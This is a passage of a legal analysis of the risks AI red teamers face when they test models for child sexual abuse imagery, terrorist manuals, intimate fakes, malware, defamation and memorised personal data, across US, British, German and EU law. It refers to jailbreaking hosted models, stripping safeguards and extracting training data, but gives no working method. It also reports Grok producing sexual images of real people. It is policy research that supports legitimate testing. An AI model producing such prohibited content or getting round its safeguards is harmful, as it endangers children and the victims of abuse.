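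Some states have written exceptions. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM, for example, exempts adversarial testing, according to Mithani. The exemption prevents conviction under that law but does not affect federal charges, because the state and federal governments are separate sovereigns and each can prosecute the same act under its own statutes. It also does not bind another state where a colleague opens the file or a server stores it. A company with staff in several states would therefore gain little from one state's exception, but the Arkansas law shows that a legislature can protect testers without legalizing the material for everyone else.

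### Testing without making the image

Thorn suggests testing a model for component concepts separately, which lets testers learn about the model without producing anything illegal. A model that can depict both children and naked adults can probably combine the two, because image generators routinely combine concepts they learned separately. A tester can check for both abilities with lawful pictures, and a developer can then remove one of the two concepts from the training data.

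Testing the components separately can underestimate or overestimate what a model will produce. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from an experiment in which her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, yet the model could still produce a combined concept, a child wearing glasses. A developer who cleans its data imperfectly may therefore feel safer than it should. A general image model that passes both component tests may also still refuse the combination, because the tests mainly measure what the model can draw and don't trigger the filters that would block the combined image.

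A developer can disconnect the image generator and test some safeguards, such as the filter that screens requests, without producing any pictures. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a hosted system. The tests also need realistic requests, and Kale, Portnoff and colleagues caution in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) that red teamers' prompts may not reflect what offenders do. They add that no public benchmark exists for checking whether filters against this material work.

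The paper, by researchers at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, calls for "image-free auditing", which would judge a model by examining its internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a neural network represent which concepts and how those parts interact. An auditor might use their methods to estimate whether a model can combine two concepts, without having it generate an image that does so. Platforms that host thousands of user-made models could in principle screen them automatically, so no employee would have to risk lasting trauma by looking at abuse images.

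Kale and colleagues described this use of interpretability as unexplored. Most existing work on explaining models by their concepts concerns text or classification, not image generation. Some related techniques for finding out what a model was trained on require prompting it for the illegal material, which the audit is meant to avoid. Researchers would normally check an audit's predictions against the model's output, but in this field that check is a crime. They can validate an audit on harmless pairs of concepts, but they would have to assume that the result also holds for the illegal pairs. An auditor also needs the model's weights, so the approach suits tester C and the developers better than outsiders who test a hosted model.

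### Proposals for federal protection

Pfefferkorn has proposed that Congress pass a narrow statute allowing companies to red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. She and Mithani also discuss three remedies that would not require Congress to act.

The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute responsible testing, as it did in 2022 for security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The president could issue an executive order. Individual companies could also reach private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work on a large scale. Small developers and academics would be the least likely to get such an agreement.

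A later administration could withdraw a letter or an order, as President Trump withdrew President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. Withdrawal would be unusually dangerous here because felonies under section 2252A have no statute of limitations. A tester who relied on the letter could argue that it would be unfair to punish her for doing what officials had said she could do, but only after being indicted. Neither a letter nor an order would stop state prosecutors, and section 2252A lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for damages. Congress could deal with all of these problems by passing a statute that expressly overrode state law and barred civil claims.

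Opponents fear that offenders would pose as testers to make or collect the material. To address this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people who work for a company or have a contract with it. Investigators could then ask the company whether it had assigned the work. That check would expose an outsider who invents a research project after his arrest, but it would do less to stop an employee who abuses his position. A statute would therefore also need rules on logging, storage and deletion. Britain's approach is to authorize particular testers.

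Limiting immunity to a company's own people would exclude tester C, who has no relationship with the developer of her model. Tester B would qualify only if the law covered people hired through a vendor. The limit also matters for children's safety, because immunity for developers would mostly improve the large commercial services, while many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models, which no company supervises after release.

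Another objection is that every successful test adds to the harm it is meant to prevent. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt write in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that with this content "the harm is done as soon as the content is created", whereas other synthetic media cause harm only when someone shares them. The objection is strongest for pictures of identifiable children, which a safe harbor could exclude. For pictures of invented children, the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Free Speech Coalition* weighs against the objection, because the Court found that making such images creates no victim.

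### Congress since the Grok scandal

In January 2026, users of the social network X caused an international scandal by having xAI's chatbot Grok turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Pfefferkorn responded in a New York Times opinion article, arguing that current law does not adequately distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. According to Newser, she called for immediate hearings and a legal safe harbor, and noted that the Justice Department had protected security researchers only after major Russian hacks.

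Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agreed that the law should change but doubted that xAI wanted a much safer model, because xAI markets Grok as unfiltered. The facts give that doubt some support. Staff could have tested Grok on pictures of consenting adults, which section 2252A does not prohibit, and discovered that it would undress people in photographs. A company might avoid testing the worst cases because of the legal risk, but that risk does not excuse a failure that lawful tests would have revealed.

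Congress has done more for victims than for testers. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who knowingly make or distribute sexually explicit fakes of them without consent. On June 29, the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots used by minors. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed neither as law on August 3, and its summaries of the two bills mention no protection for red teaming. H.R. 1283, a House bill to prohibit child pornography produced with AI, had been introduced but had not advanced. If Congress enacted it without an exception for testing, testers could face one more offense.

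The closest thing to a safe harbor is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary practices for finding and removing known CSAM from training data, and give legal protection to companies that follow them in good faith. This would help developers who clean datasets, but not testers who prompt the finished model. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

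## Sexual images of children: Britain's authorized testers and European law

Britain has enacted a law that can protect people who test whether a model will produce sexual images of children, a version of what American researchers want from Congress. It protects only testers whom the government authorizes, and the government does not appear to have authorized anyone yet. Other testers in Britain face offenses broader than the federal ones in the United States. The European Union has banned AI systems that generate such images, but the legal exposure of people who test those systems still depends on each country's criminal law.

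### Making and possessing images in Britain

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made with computer graphics or in any other way, and the child does not have to exist. AI-generated images qualify, according to the UK Government's Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 bans possessing such images, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bans possessing some pornographic drawings and cartoons of children.

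British law has no equivalent of the American defense that no real child was involved, or of *Stanley*'s protection for obscene material kept at home. It also makes age easier to prove, because under the 1978 Act a pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if its predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, even if the figure has some adult features.

Prosecutors still have to prove a state of mind. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a person makes an image only by a deliberate act, knowing that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent picture of a child. That covers a tester who asks a model for such a picture and gets one, but not a tester who gets one unexpectedly.

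A person charged with possession can plead a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research could be such a reason but said courts may be skeptical. This defense does not apply to making an image, so a researcher who generated the pictures herself would need another defense. The 1978 Act does excuse making an image where that is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that testing a model prevents crime, but the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this material.

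### The image-generator offense

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in the spring, makes it an offense to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating sexual abuse images of children, or in facilitating their creation. It is also an offense to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offenses for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

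Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. In its factsheet, the UK Government assures AI developers that the offense will not criminalize them. The wording of the offense supports that assurance for a general image model, which someone could misuse but nobody made or adapted for this use. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and the section does not mention motive. A red teamer who retrains a model on lawful pictures to find out how easily an offender could remove its safeguards has arguably adapted a thing for the prohibited use. A saved jailbreak prompt written to obtain these images might also count as such a thing, because it is information in electronic form.

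An accused person has a defense if she proves one of the following:

- she received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time (for possession only)
- she did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was (for possession and supply)
- she acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings
- she belonged to one of the intelligence agencies and acted for its purposes
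- she worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work

A website operator that stores a user's model also commits no offense if it did not know what the model was and promptly removes it after finding out.

The crime-prevention defense is the most useful to testers. It could protect a charity that keeps an offender's model to study it, but it applies only to charges concerning the model itself. If the charity runs the model, each realistic image produced can lead to a separate charge under the 1978 Act.

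Written findings also carry some risk. It is already an offense to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. Section 75 extends this to advice on creating the images. A red-teaming report that explains how to make a model produce them could fall under the extended offense, although its owner could plead a legitimate reason for having it.

In late August 2026, the official text still marked sections 72 and 75 as not in force, and no order bringing them into force appears to have been made since.

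### How the technology testing defense works

Section 111 does not itself protect anyone. It lets the Secretary of State (in practice the Home Secretary) create defenses for people whom he or she authorizes to carry out "technology testing activities". Several things have to happen before a tester can rely on one:

1. The government drafts regulations. Where they deal with matters devolved to Scotland or Northern Ireland, it must first consult the Scottish ministers or Northern Ireland's Department of Justice.
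2. Both houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorizes particular testers, who can include the government's own staff. Parliament does not vote on individual authorizations.
4. The tester follows any conditions, which may appear in the regulations or come from the Secretary of State. She may also have to pay a fee that covers the government's costs.

Technology testing activities are those carried out during, or in connection with, a test to find out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to create it. The words "in connection with" should allow the regulations to cover storing and reporting the output as well as prompting the model.

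"Prohibited material" means anything that can give rise to an offense listed in section 112. The original bill covered only child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the government extended the power to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. The table shows how the list applies to someone testing for child abuse material in England and Wales.

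| What the tester does | Law | Maximum sentence | Can the regulations protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a realistic image | Protection of Children Act 1978 | 10 years | Yes |
| Possesses a realistic image | Criminal Justice Act 1988 | 5 years | Yes |
| Possesses a prohibited drawing | Coroners and Justice Act 2009 | 3 years | Yes |
| Makes or possesses an image generator | Section 72, once in force | 5 years | Yes |
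| Possesses advice on abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015 | 3 years | Yes |
| Gains unauthorized access to a provider's system | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | 2 years | No |

Because the Computer Misuse Act is not on the list, a charity with government authorization would still need the provider's permission to jailbreak a hosted model. Without it, the charity could breach the provider's terms and face the same arguments about unauthorized access as tester A. It could avoid both problems by testing an open-weight model whose license allows this. The defense covers only British offenses, so an American company that ran its tests in London but stored the images on a server in Virginia would still be subject to US federal law, which has no such exception.

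The UK government explained its design in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. It wanted to be able to add testers quickly, and it regarded choosing them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It also wanted to be able to suspend or withdraw an authorization, and to create a new offense, punishable only by a fine, for authorized testers who break their conditions.

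The Act does not specify whether such a tester would also lose the defense. If she did, a mistake in storing files could expose her to prosecution for making or possessing the images. The regulations should settle this, because few organizations would volunteer if a minor breach could lead to a sentence of up to ten years.

Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since June 29, 2026, so the government already has the power to make the regulations, but it does not appear to have made any.

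### The AI Security Institute's protocol with Thorn

The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped shape the legislation and has published a protocol with Thorn. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the protocol explains how developers and the platforms that host models should act on test results and manage risks that formal testing misses. It does not set out a procedure for testing models.

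It sets out principles for developers on building models that are harder to prompt or adapt into producing the material. It also suggests monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse on hosting platforms, and lists unsolved problems, such as how to detect abuse images reliably in training data.

AISI is still working with the Home Office on the rules for the testing itself, and it plans to consult companies, child safety organizations, police and academics. The rules are meant to stop images from leaking, define what testers may do, and protect the wellbeing of the people who look at the results.

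### Who is likely to get permission

AISI expects the government to authorize "a small number of organisations", and gives AI developers and charities as examples. Developers would gain the most, because before releasing a model they could try to make it produce the images, fix it if it did, and check that the fix worked. At present most rely on indirect methods, which can give misleading results.

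Under the British scheme, a charity such as Thorn could test models that other people built, including open-weight ones. The scheme could therefore cover more testing than Pfefferkorn's proposal for the United States, which covers only companies' own staff and contractors.

Independent academics have less reason to expect authorization. Section 111 does not exclude them, but AISI mentions them as people to consult about the rules, not as people it expects to do the testing. Fees and secure storage would also be a heavier burden for a university group than for a large company. There is a good argument for keeping the number of testers small, because each organization that holds the images is another place they could leak from, and officials can inspect only so many. The drawback is that the government would decide which outsiders may check a developer's claims.

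The Act leaves open whether the defense covers crowdworkers. If the Home Office authorizes a developer, the regulations could extend the defense to people hired through a vendor or limit it to named employees.

Even a generous scheme would leave much of the problem unsolved. AISI acknowledges that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run on their own computers.

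### A German study of developers' liability

The British offense targets people who adapt a model for abuse. In Germany, someone who publishes an ordinary model might also be criminally liable for what users make with it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when this could happen.

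The researchers started with a simple scenario. A developer trains a general-purpose image model, applies up-to-date safeguards and releases it for download. A user in Germany downloads it and deliberately generates a realistic abuse image. They then varied eleven features of the scenario, such as the model's purpose, its safeguards and whether the developer hosts it. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analyzed the scenarios under section 184b of the Criminal Code. Their first answers differed, but they resolved every disagreement through discussion.

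They concluded that the user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model, who could be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, may be guilty of aiding the offense. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the company cannot be convicted. A person can have the necessary intent if she foresees the crime and accepts that it may happen, but carelessness is not enough.

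Several features affect how easily a prosecutor could prove this:

- **Safeguards.** State-of-the-art safeguards make liability unlikely. Missing or outdated ones suggest that the developer accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, they must be up to date when the user downloads it, which may be years after its release.
- **Modification.** If someone else retrains the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, though the original developer is not entirely safe.
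- **Purpose.** Advertising a model for nudity helps to prove intent, and advertising it for abuse images makes the intent clear.
- **Terms of use.** A ban on abuse images does not protect the developer, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that she foresaw the risk.

The last conclusion is open to challenge. A ban shows that the developer foresaw the misuse, but a defense lawyer would say the ban also shows that she did not accept it.

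The study also found that hosting a model abroad may not protect researchers, because Germany claims the power to prosecute these offenses even when they take place elsewhere and involve no Germans. It advises researchers to release image models in stages and warns about permanent archives, where they cannot update the safeguards or withdraw a model that people are misusing.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that other German lawyers might disagree with them. They knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, but they recall that in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached abuse images through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

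Under their reasoning, a developer is easier to convict if a tester reports that its model produces abuse images and it then does nothing, because the report gives it knowledge of the problem. They do not discuss how this affects red teaming, but some companies might prefer not to find out. Refusing to test is not safe either, since a prosecutor could treat weak safeguards as acceptance of the risk.

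The study recommends red teaming but does not address whether the tester commits a crime. Under its analysis of users, someone who deliberately generates a realistic image is the main offender, whatever the reason. Section 184b, however, exempts some acts that serve only a public task, an agreement with a state authority or a professional duty. A tester with such an agreement would have the best claim to the exemption. It is less certain whether a company's instruction to red team a model creates such a professional duty.

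### The revised EU directive

On June 22, 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to revise the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The revision adds offenses such as producing or possessing instruction manuals for abuse and raises the maximum penalties for several crimes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). AI-generated material is one of the revision's targets, according to *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026), an AFP report published by Digital Journal.

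The Parliament's list of the main changes does not include an exemption for testing AI models. The 2011 directive leaves some room for one, because it requires countries to punish people who act "without right" and its preamble lets countries provide a defense for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. If the revised text keeps that wording, a country could protect testers but would not have to. Prosecutors apply the national laws that implement a directive, so a tester needs to check the law of the country she works in.

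### The AI Act's ban

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The same ban covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. It applies to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

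The EU ban does not cover a general image model merely because someone might misuse it. A provider may sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Providers therefore have good reason to test their safeguards, but the most direct test would produce the images that criminal law forbids.

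The Act's general rules exempt research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that red teams its own unreleased model in a laboratory should therefore be outside the ban. The exemption does not cover an outsider who tests a released model, and a regulator could argue that she is "using" a banned system. She could answer that one successful jailbreak does not prove the safeguards inadequate, so the ban may not apply to the system.

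The Commission may clarify the point in its guidelines for the ban. It is consulting on a draft until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But neither guidelines on the AI Act nor its exemption for testing before release can create a defense to a criminal charge, so a developer in Munich could comply with the Act and still violate section 184b.

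### Testers B and C in Britain and Germany

Tester B would be at greater risk doing his job in Britain than in the United States. The first unexpected picture of an apparent child should not make him guilty in either country. But if he kept using the prompt that produced it, British prosecutors would only need to show he knew that another such picture was likely. He could not argue that the figure has no real age, because the test is the impression the picture gives.

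He could reasonably argue that his job gave him a legitimate reason to possess the first picture, at least until he could report it. That argument would weaken if the vendor kept the pictures indefinitely. In Germany, a prosecutor might claim that by continuing he accepted the risk of further illegal pictures.

Government authorization might not protect him even if it covered crowdworkers. The British defense applies to tests that look for prohibited material, but he is told to look for sexual content in general, most of which is lawful. An authorized developer would do better to state in its test plan that it is also checking for sexual images of children, so that if one appears unexpectedly, it comes from an authorized test.

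Tester C faces little risk under the image offenses as long as her model produces only text. But if she asked it for advice on grooming children and saved the answer, British law could treat the file as a paedophile manual, and she would have to prove that she had a legitimate reason for possessing it.

In Britain, working privately at home would not protect a tester who checked whether an open-weight image model could produce abuse images. In Germany, it would not protect her if the images were realistic. She could apply for British authorization once the regulations exist, and she would not need a relationship with the model's developer. If she also removed the model's safeguards and published her version, the German study suggests that she would be more responsible than the original developer for what other people made with it.

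## Extremist, dangerous, intimate and personal content

Many countries punish every step in handling sexual images of children, from making one to keeping it. Laws on other forbidden content usually punish one particular act, so whether they apply to a private test depends on the act. A tester who elicits a text and shows it to nobody has generated it and perhaps kept it, but she has not published it and normally does not intend a further crime.

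| What the law punishes | Examples | Does it cover a private test? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Fake intimate images of real adults in Britain | Yes |
| Possessing | Information useful to terrorists in Britain | Yes, if the tester saves the output |
| Publishing | Nazi symbols in Germany, intimate fakes under US federal law, defamation | No |
| Intending or knowingly helping a further crime | Weapons instructions in the United States, most malicious code | Only if the tester has that intent or knowledge |

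Data protection law does not fit this scheme, because it regulates almost anything a tester can do with information about a real person.

### Extremist and dangerous text in the United States

The First Amendment protects most text that a tester could elicit, including racist propaganda, praise for terrorists and false medical claims. The exceptions are narrow, and most depend on the speaker's state of mind. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if she intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A tester who elicits a call for violence and reads it alone does not meet that standard.

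Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. A tester can also invoke the First Amendment right to receive information, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Stanley*.

Instructions for weapons are the exception most relevant to red teaming. Section 842(p) of Title 18 prohibits teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to do so. The prohibition applies if the defendant intends the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

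The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces the law to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, after which a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online within hours. Free-speech concerns helped delay the ban over three Congresses, and the requirement of intent or knowledge was meant to address them. That requirement also protects testers. A tester who saves bomb-making instructions in a private file has distributed nothing, and one who reports them to the provider expects it to fix a filter. Even a tester who publishes them and suspects that some reader might misuse them does not, from that suspicion alone, know of a particular person's plan.

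Publishers who want to help criminals have less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist murderers. A tester would not concede that, but prosecutors could look for evidence of such intent in her messages.

### Possessing information in Britain

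Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offense to collect, record, possess or view online information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew she had the document and knew what kind of information it contained, but they do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The information must also be of practical use to a terrorist, not just useful to people in general, so the section covers bomb-making instructions but not ordinary propaganda.

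Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws until November 2026, concluded in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that a private conversation with a chatbot does not violate the laws against encouraging terrorism, however inflammatory the prompts, because no other person sees it. According to TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*, Hall had tried such conversations himself, posing as an ordinary member of the public, and one chatbot freely glorified Islamic State.

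But section 58 does cover attack instructions that a user obtains from a model. Hall also thinks it could cover possession of a model specially adapted to give such instructions, because the program itself would be the useful information.

A defendant can plead a "reasonable excuse", and the Act now names academic research and journalism as examples. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise this defense, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *AY, R. v* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a person's purpose can provide the excuse, and mentioned a genuine research student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare. The judges accepted that the more dangerous the information, the harder it is to excuse having it.

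The defense may not prevent an arrest. In 2008 Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual for his research and sent it to an administrator who had access to a printer. The university called the police after the manual was found on the administrator's computer. Police held both men for six days and released them without charge, as Newman (2008) reported in *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law*. According to Times Higher Education, police then warned Sabir by letter that he risked re-arrest if he had the manual again, and that the university did not consider research a legitimate reason for him to have it. The police later paid him £20,000 to settle his claim, according to Soni's *Student compensated after terror arrest* (2011).

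Josh Walker stood trial on terrorism charges after he printed *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which contains bomb recipes, for a role-playing exercise at Aberystwyth University. The students burned their papers afterwards, but he forgot the book. Prosecutors accepted that he was not planning an attack but argued that a radicalized person could have found his copy. The judge let the case proceed even though anyone could buy versions of the book on Amazon. A jury acquitted Walker in October 2017, according to The Intercept's *How the U.K. Prosecuted a Student on Terrorism Charges* (2017). In *Is your library criminal* (2017), his lawyer, Bennathan, contrasted the case with an assurance once given in Parliament that such circumstances would never arise.

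Parliament added the words about academic research in 2019, so a student in either man's position would now have a clearer defense. An independent tester or a company employee would still have to persuade a jury that her work was academic research or that she had another reasonable excuse. Prosecutors use the section, and Hall (2026) reported in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that eight of the 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offenses in England and Wales in 2024 faced a main charge involving terrorist manuals.

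### Symbols and incitement in Germany

Section 86a of the German Criminal Code bans the symbols of unconstitutional organizations, such as swastikas, SS runes and the slogan "Sieg Heil", and carries up to three years in prison. A person can violate it without supporting the organization, because the law aims to keep the symbols out of public life altogether. *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, describes two ways to display them lawfully.

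Courts allow a use that expresses opposition to the organization if any viewer can see the opposition immediately, as with a crossed-out swastika. Irony may not be clear enough. The Code also exempts acts that serve research, teaching, art, news reporting or similar purposes. This exemption suits a tester better, since raw model output seldom shows obvious opposition to what it depicts.

The ban covers public use, dissemination, and producing or stocking material for those purposes, but not a purely private test. The Bavarian court BayObLG held in *Strafbarkeit nach § 86a StGB wegen Verwendens einer ein Hakenkreuz enthaltenden Karikatur* (2023) that sharing a swastika image with about 13,000 Twitter followers was public use.

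Section 130 prohibits inciting hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, and denying the Holocaust. The maximum sentence is five years. The research exemption applies to most of these offenses, including disseminating hateful material and denying the Holocaust, but not to direct incitement. According to juraexamen.info, a website for law students, Germany's highest criminal court treats putting a file on the internet as dissemination. A researcher who posts hateful outputs online therefore depends on the exemption.

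### One manual in three countries

Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to write a manual for a neo-Nazi group. The manual explains how to build a bomb, calls for attacks on a minority and contains a banned slogan. She saves it in a private log, reports it to the provider and later publishes it in full in a dataset of jailbreak results. Leaving aside export controls, her legal exposure depends on where she works.

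| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | Lawful | A crime unless she has a reasonable excuse | Lawful unless she plans an attack or unlawful dissemination |
| Report to the provider | Lawful | She still needs an excuse, but the report supports it | Probably lawful |
| Public dataset | Lawful unless she intends or knows of a violent use | High risk under several laws | Depends largely on the research exemption |

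In Britain, her report to the provider is evidence of why she kept the manual. But the provider's employee who opens the manual also possesses it and needs his own excuse. The Nottingham administrator was in that position, and his university saw "no reasonable rationale" for him to have the document.

Publishing the manual would be much riskier. Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 punishes anyone who disseminates material useful to terrorists if she intends to assist terrorism or is reckless about doing so. If she posted working bomb instructions on the open internet, she would struggle to deny that she was aware of the danger. Section 54 of the 2000 Act bans making weapons instructions generally available, with a maximum sentence of life. She has a defense if she acted wholly for a purpose other than assisting terrorism. The passages about the minority could also violate the Public Order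 Act 1986 if she intended to stir up racial hatred or was likely to do so. Releasing them in a restricted-access dataset makes that less likely than posting them publicly.

In Germany, section 91 of the Criminal Code punishes making instructions for serious political violence accessible to others in circumstances likely to encourage such violence. It exempts research and teaching, and a dataset that accompanies a paper would fit the exemption better than an unexplained file on a forum. The bomb instructions also raise a problem under the Weapons Act, which bans instructing others how to make firebombs and improvised explosives. That Act has no general exemption for research, though the Federal Criminal Police Office can grant individual exceptions.

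A person who elicits dangerous instructions from an AI could avoid most of the legal risk of publishing her findings by describing the result and leaving out the instructions. In Britain she would also need to delete the instructions from her log, because the British offense does not depend on publication.

### Sexual images of real adults

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent. The Act covers realistic AI-generated fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries". For a fake, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended the publication to cause harm or that it did cause harm. The maximum sentence is two years. A tester who generates a fake and keeps it does not violate the Act, though state laws vary. The Act also exempts reasonable, good-faith disclosures for a legitimate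 scientific or educational purpose, which should protect a tester who shows a sample to the provider.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 prohibits intentionally creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or requesting one, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). If a prompt to a model counts as a request, a tester could commit an offense even when the model refuses. The tester could plead a reasonable excuse, but using photographs of adults who have agreed to the test would be safer, because both offenses require a lack of consent.

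Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offenses for making or supplying "nudification" tools and for creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. A researcher who strips a model's safeguards and shares the result should check whether these provisions are in force and whether they cover the modified model. The Act also widens the law on illegal pornography to include depictions of strangulation, so an image could cause her legal trouble even if it shows no real person. The planned defense for authorized testers could extend to some of this adult material.

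### Malicious code

American law generally does not punish a tester for possessing ransomware that a model wrote for her. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies if she sends the code and intentionally damages someone else's computer, attempts to do so, or conspires with others to do so. Spyware is riskier because federal law bans possessing devices designed mainly for secretly intercepting communications, and courts have disagreed about whether software alone can be such a device.

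Distributing the material changes a person's legal position. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2019 to charges over banking malware he had written and helped to sell. A tester who sends a sample to the provider to help improve a filter has no comparable purpose.

Under Britain's tools offense, a tester may make and keep malware as long as she does not intend anyone to use it for a computer crime. Publishing it is riskier, because she can be liable if she believes someone is likely to misuse it. Germany's tools offense applies more clearly to malware than to a jailbreak prompt, but prosecutors would still have to show that the tester was preparing a crime.

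### Defamation

A false and damaging statement about a real person is defamatory only if someone communicates it to a third party. A tester who elicits a false accusation and reads it alone has not done so. A single recipient is enough, so a report to the provider technically counts as publication, but the report is unlikely to damage anyone's reputation if the tester says the claim is false.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist did not believe the accusation and the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

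A tester who publishes the accusation has less protection, since the law generally treats a person who repeats a libel as responsible for it. She can say clearly that the accusation is false, but someone may copy the passage without her explanation. Replacing the name removes the problem, usually without weakening the research. Britain requires proof of serious harm to reputation and protects peer-reviewed statements in academic journals unless the author acted with malice.

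### Personal data extracted from a model

Models can memorize information about real people. In 2023, a team that included Google DeepMind researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers collecting, storing, consulting and disclosing personal data, so it applies even to a log that nobody else can see. A researcher who plans to publish cannot rely on the exemption for purely personal activities. If she decides why and how to extract the data, she becomes a "controller", the person responsible for complying with the regulation. Personal data includes invented accusations about an identifiable person.

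A researcher needs a legal basis for processing personal data in the test. A private researcher could claim a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned, while a public university might rely on its public task. Processing information about health, religion or sexuality requires an additional ground, and the ground for research must have a basis in EU or national law.

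The GDPR relaxes some duties for research but does not exempt it. Under Article 89, a researcher must have safeguards, such as collecting no more data than she needs and replacing names with codes where possible. With those safeguards, she may keep the data for longer and can refuse a request to delete it if deletion would seriously impair the research. If she did not get the data directly from the people it concerns, she need not inform each of them when that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. These rules favor a log that records how often a model leaked an address over one that preserves every address. Publishing the addresses would be hard to justify, because readers can understand the weakness without them.

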